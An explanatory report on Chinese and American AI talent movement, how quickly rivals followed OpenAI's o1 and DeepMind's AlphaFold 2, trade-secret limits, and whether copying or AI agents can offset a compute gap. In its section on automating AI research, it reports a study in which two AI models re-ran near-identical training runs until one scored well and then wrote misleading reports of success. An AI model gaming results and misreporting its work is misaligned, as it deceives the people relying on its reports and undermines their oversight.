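In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published a study of the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Its best-known finding, that over half had never had an affiliation outside China, covers only the 271 whose affiliations Hoover could trace. Of those, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. If the other 85 are included, the share could be anywhere from 41 to 65 per cent.

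Foreign experience may have been more common among the central figures. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers were in the group with purely Chinese careers, though the records for some of the other 21 may be incomplete. The 80 authors who had once had an American affiliation were the most cited group, and most are now in China.

The Hoover researchers conclude that American institutions train people who then leave. Their sample can't show how often this happens, because they started with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. A Chinese researcher who trained at Stanford and stayed at Google would not be in the sample. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States, so their study is the better guide to how many leave.

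### Senior researchers who returned in 2026

Sheehan and Zhuang's data stop in 2025, and departures may have increased since. Liu (2026) reports in *The returnees* that a growing number of AI researchers are going back to China. KrASIA cites Yao Shunyu, a top OpenAI researcher who moved to the Chinese company Tencent. A doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA that about 30 per cent of the AI researchers the student knew went home. This is one person's impression, and those researchers may have been at an earlier stage of their careers than the 100 in the Carnegie study.

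Other reports cover all the sciences. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) ranges from a Nobel Prize winner to the creator of a plant-identification app. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counts more than a dozen very prominent scientists who left the United States for China that year. Neither gives the number of comparable people who stayed, so they can't show whether the rate of departures has risen in AI.

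There is better evidence that returning scientists help their new colleagues. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describes a study of chemistry, physics and the life sciences, in which the number of returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. After a local scientist first wrote a paper with a returnee, a citation-based measure of the local scientist's work rose by about 8 per cent that year and 15 per cent after three years. The gains were mainly in chemistry and physics, so the benefit to AI researchers might be larger or smaller.

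| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and Zhuang | Departures from a fixed group, 2019–2025 | 10 of 100 went to China |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Where conference authors worked in 2025 | 41% in China, 34% in the United States |
| Hoover Institution | The people behind one company's papers | 145 of 271 had purely Chinese careers |
| South China Morning Post | Prominent individuals in all sciences | 10 moves from the United States and Britain |
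| Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions | Yearly returns in other sciences | 1,409 in 2022 |

These findings are compatible. Few established researchers had left the United States by 2025, but a few of those who left were very important, and China was training many more researchers at home. If the United States had persuaded every Chinese researcher to stay, China would not have had Yang, but DeepSeek would still have had at least 145 of its authors.

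### What researchers can take to a new employer

American researchers also move between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, joined Anthropic in 2024 and left for a new company about six months later. Epoch AI notes in its newsletter *Keeping up with the GPTs* that the richest companies often hire researchers away from rivals at very high salaries. Even junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

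Chinese companies lose staff to one another too. According to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI team in a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. One returning researcher's knowledge may therefore soon reach several Chinese companies.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids almost all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also prevents judges from blocking a new job merely because of what a person knows. Researchers who move can still use their general skills, such as recognizing when a training run is going wrong, and anything their old employer has published.

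AI researchers who change jobs are not allowed to take confidential documents, as Linwei Ding did at Google, or to use trade secrets they remember. A trade secret is valuable information that the employer has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. An unpublished recipe for mixing training data would probably count. American export rules can also require a licence before anyone shares controlled technology with a foreign national.

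Knowledge of failed experiments is harder to protect. Under the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most American states' trade secret laws, a secret can include proof that a process does not work. But researchers who change jobs can't forget which ideas failed, and a former employer would struggle to prove that they avoided an idea because they knew it had failed. This knowledge could save a rival a lot of computing power. It goes out of date, although good judgement lasts longer, as it did for Qian Xuesen.

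Trade-secret law does not protect a company from a rival that works out the same method for itself.

### How quickly others followed OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It was the first reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more training and more time to think, but it did not publish the method and hid the model's full reasoning.

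DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later. According to Epoch AI's database, xAI's Grok-3 mini followed on 19 February and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February.

These intervals are a poor measure of how long rediscovery took. The Epoch AI newsletter repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic spent most of the five months on training, testing and preparing a product. OpenAI's lead was also longer than the gap between releases, because it must have had a working model before it announced one.

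DeepSeek was well prepared because it had published a suitable training method, called GRPO, in early 2024. The model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

score = (reward for the attempt − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Subtracting the average (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.43) gives each correct attempt a score of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the correct attempts. DeepSeek used this method for R1. OpenAI's announcement gave DeepSeek good reason to spend heavily on a method it already had.

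Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 calculations, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. A follower can often avoid some of the leader's false starts. Rivals could also train their models on o1's answers, a method called distillation, which may have helped some of them.

### The near-copy of AlphaFold 2

In November 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a competition to predict the shapes of proteins. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team published it on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published the full details of AlphaFold 2.

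According to Epoch AI, the academics knew that AlphaFold 2 compared the sequences of related proteins and predicted the three-dimensional structure directly. They also knew what general kinds of neural network it used, but not its exact design or how DeepMind had trained it.

RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3 per cent on a measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2 per cent:

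(100 − 80.3) ÷ (100 − 90.2) ≈ 2

The academic system was therefore twice as far from a perfect score. The outline had got the team most of the way, but the details it left out still affected the score.

The followers in both cases knew where to look, because OpenAI had named its general training approach and DeepMind had described its network in outline. Neither case therefore shows what a rival could do with only the news of a success. With only the news, the followers would have known that the search was worthwhile but might have spent months on the wrong methods. A team inventing from scratch would not have known that the search was worthwhile. Some teams might still have built reasoning models before long, since DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, but nobody can say how much later than they actually did.

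### Can borrowed ideas make up for fewer chips?

Epoch AI doubts that copying the leaders' methods can overcome a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Leaders can copy their followers too, especially when the followers publish their models and papers. Researchers also move in both directions. Suppose that a new method doubles what everyone can do with a given amount of computing power:

before: 10 ÷ 1 = 10

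after: (10 × 2) ÷ (1 × 2) = 10

The leader's advantage hasn't changed. Some methods even help the leader more, because they work better in larger training runs. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, is one example.

Copying also takes time and chips. A company that understood a rival's new method the day it was released might still need three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept improving its own model. The follower also has to find out which details matter. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. If they could copy everything, they would not need so many experiments.

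This is a good argument that copying alone won't let a follower catch up. But copying can stop the gap from growing. Suppose that the leader's discoveries triple the value of its computing power each year, and that a follower with a tenth as much invents nothing. The leader's effective advantage after two years would be:

without copying: 10 × 3 × 3 = 90

with immediate copying: 10

Real followers copy with a delay and also make their own discoveries, so the truth is somewhere in between. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A follower with far fewer chips could hardly have stayed that close if the leaders' methods had remained secret.

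### Could AI replace missing experts?

A country without enough skilled researchers might use AI systems to do the research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, called SDPO, lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye chose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 because neither had seen the SDPO paper. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to improve on a strong existing method.

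Sol achieved at most 35 per cent of the human method's gain, and with a much slower method. At a similar training time, it achieved only 15 per cent, apparently by reusing older ideas. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, then wrote misleading reports of their success, which might have fooled a country with no experts of its own.

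Followers often have an easier task, because they can read about a method someone else invented. Owen and Bye tested this too. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, partly rebuilt the method and got the best score of any model, though still below the original result. Fable 5.1 also seems to have seen the paper, but it abandoned the method after several bad experiments. An experienced researcher might have been able to tell whether the method or the code was at fault. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text of the paper.

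The test covers only one method, and human researchers also have trouble reproducing each other's work. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe a broader test with 45 research tasks. Each score is the share of the gap between an existing solution and a perfect one that the model closes. If the existing solution solves 11 per cent of the problems and the model reaches 74 per cent:

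(74 − 11) ÷ (100 − 11) ≈ 71 per cent

The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7 per cent. On tasks about pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent. These scores are not percentages of an expert's ability, because a perfect score is sometimes impossible and Yi and Gosai give no human scores for comparison. The models often stopped early or tested the wrong ideas.

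But they are improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9 per cent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. AI agents already beat human experts at some narrower tasks where a computer can score every attempt, such as speeding up the training of a small language model.

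A follower could therefore soon fill some gaps in its staff by renting or downloading a good model. It would still need chips for the experiments, and AI as Normal Technology warns that computing power and real-world data could limit progress even if AI agents become good researchers. Epoch AI expects the leaders to benefit more, because they can run more copies of better models. A company with ten times as many chips as its rival could run ten times as many projects like Sol's.
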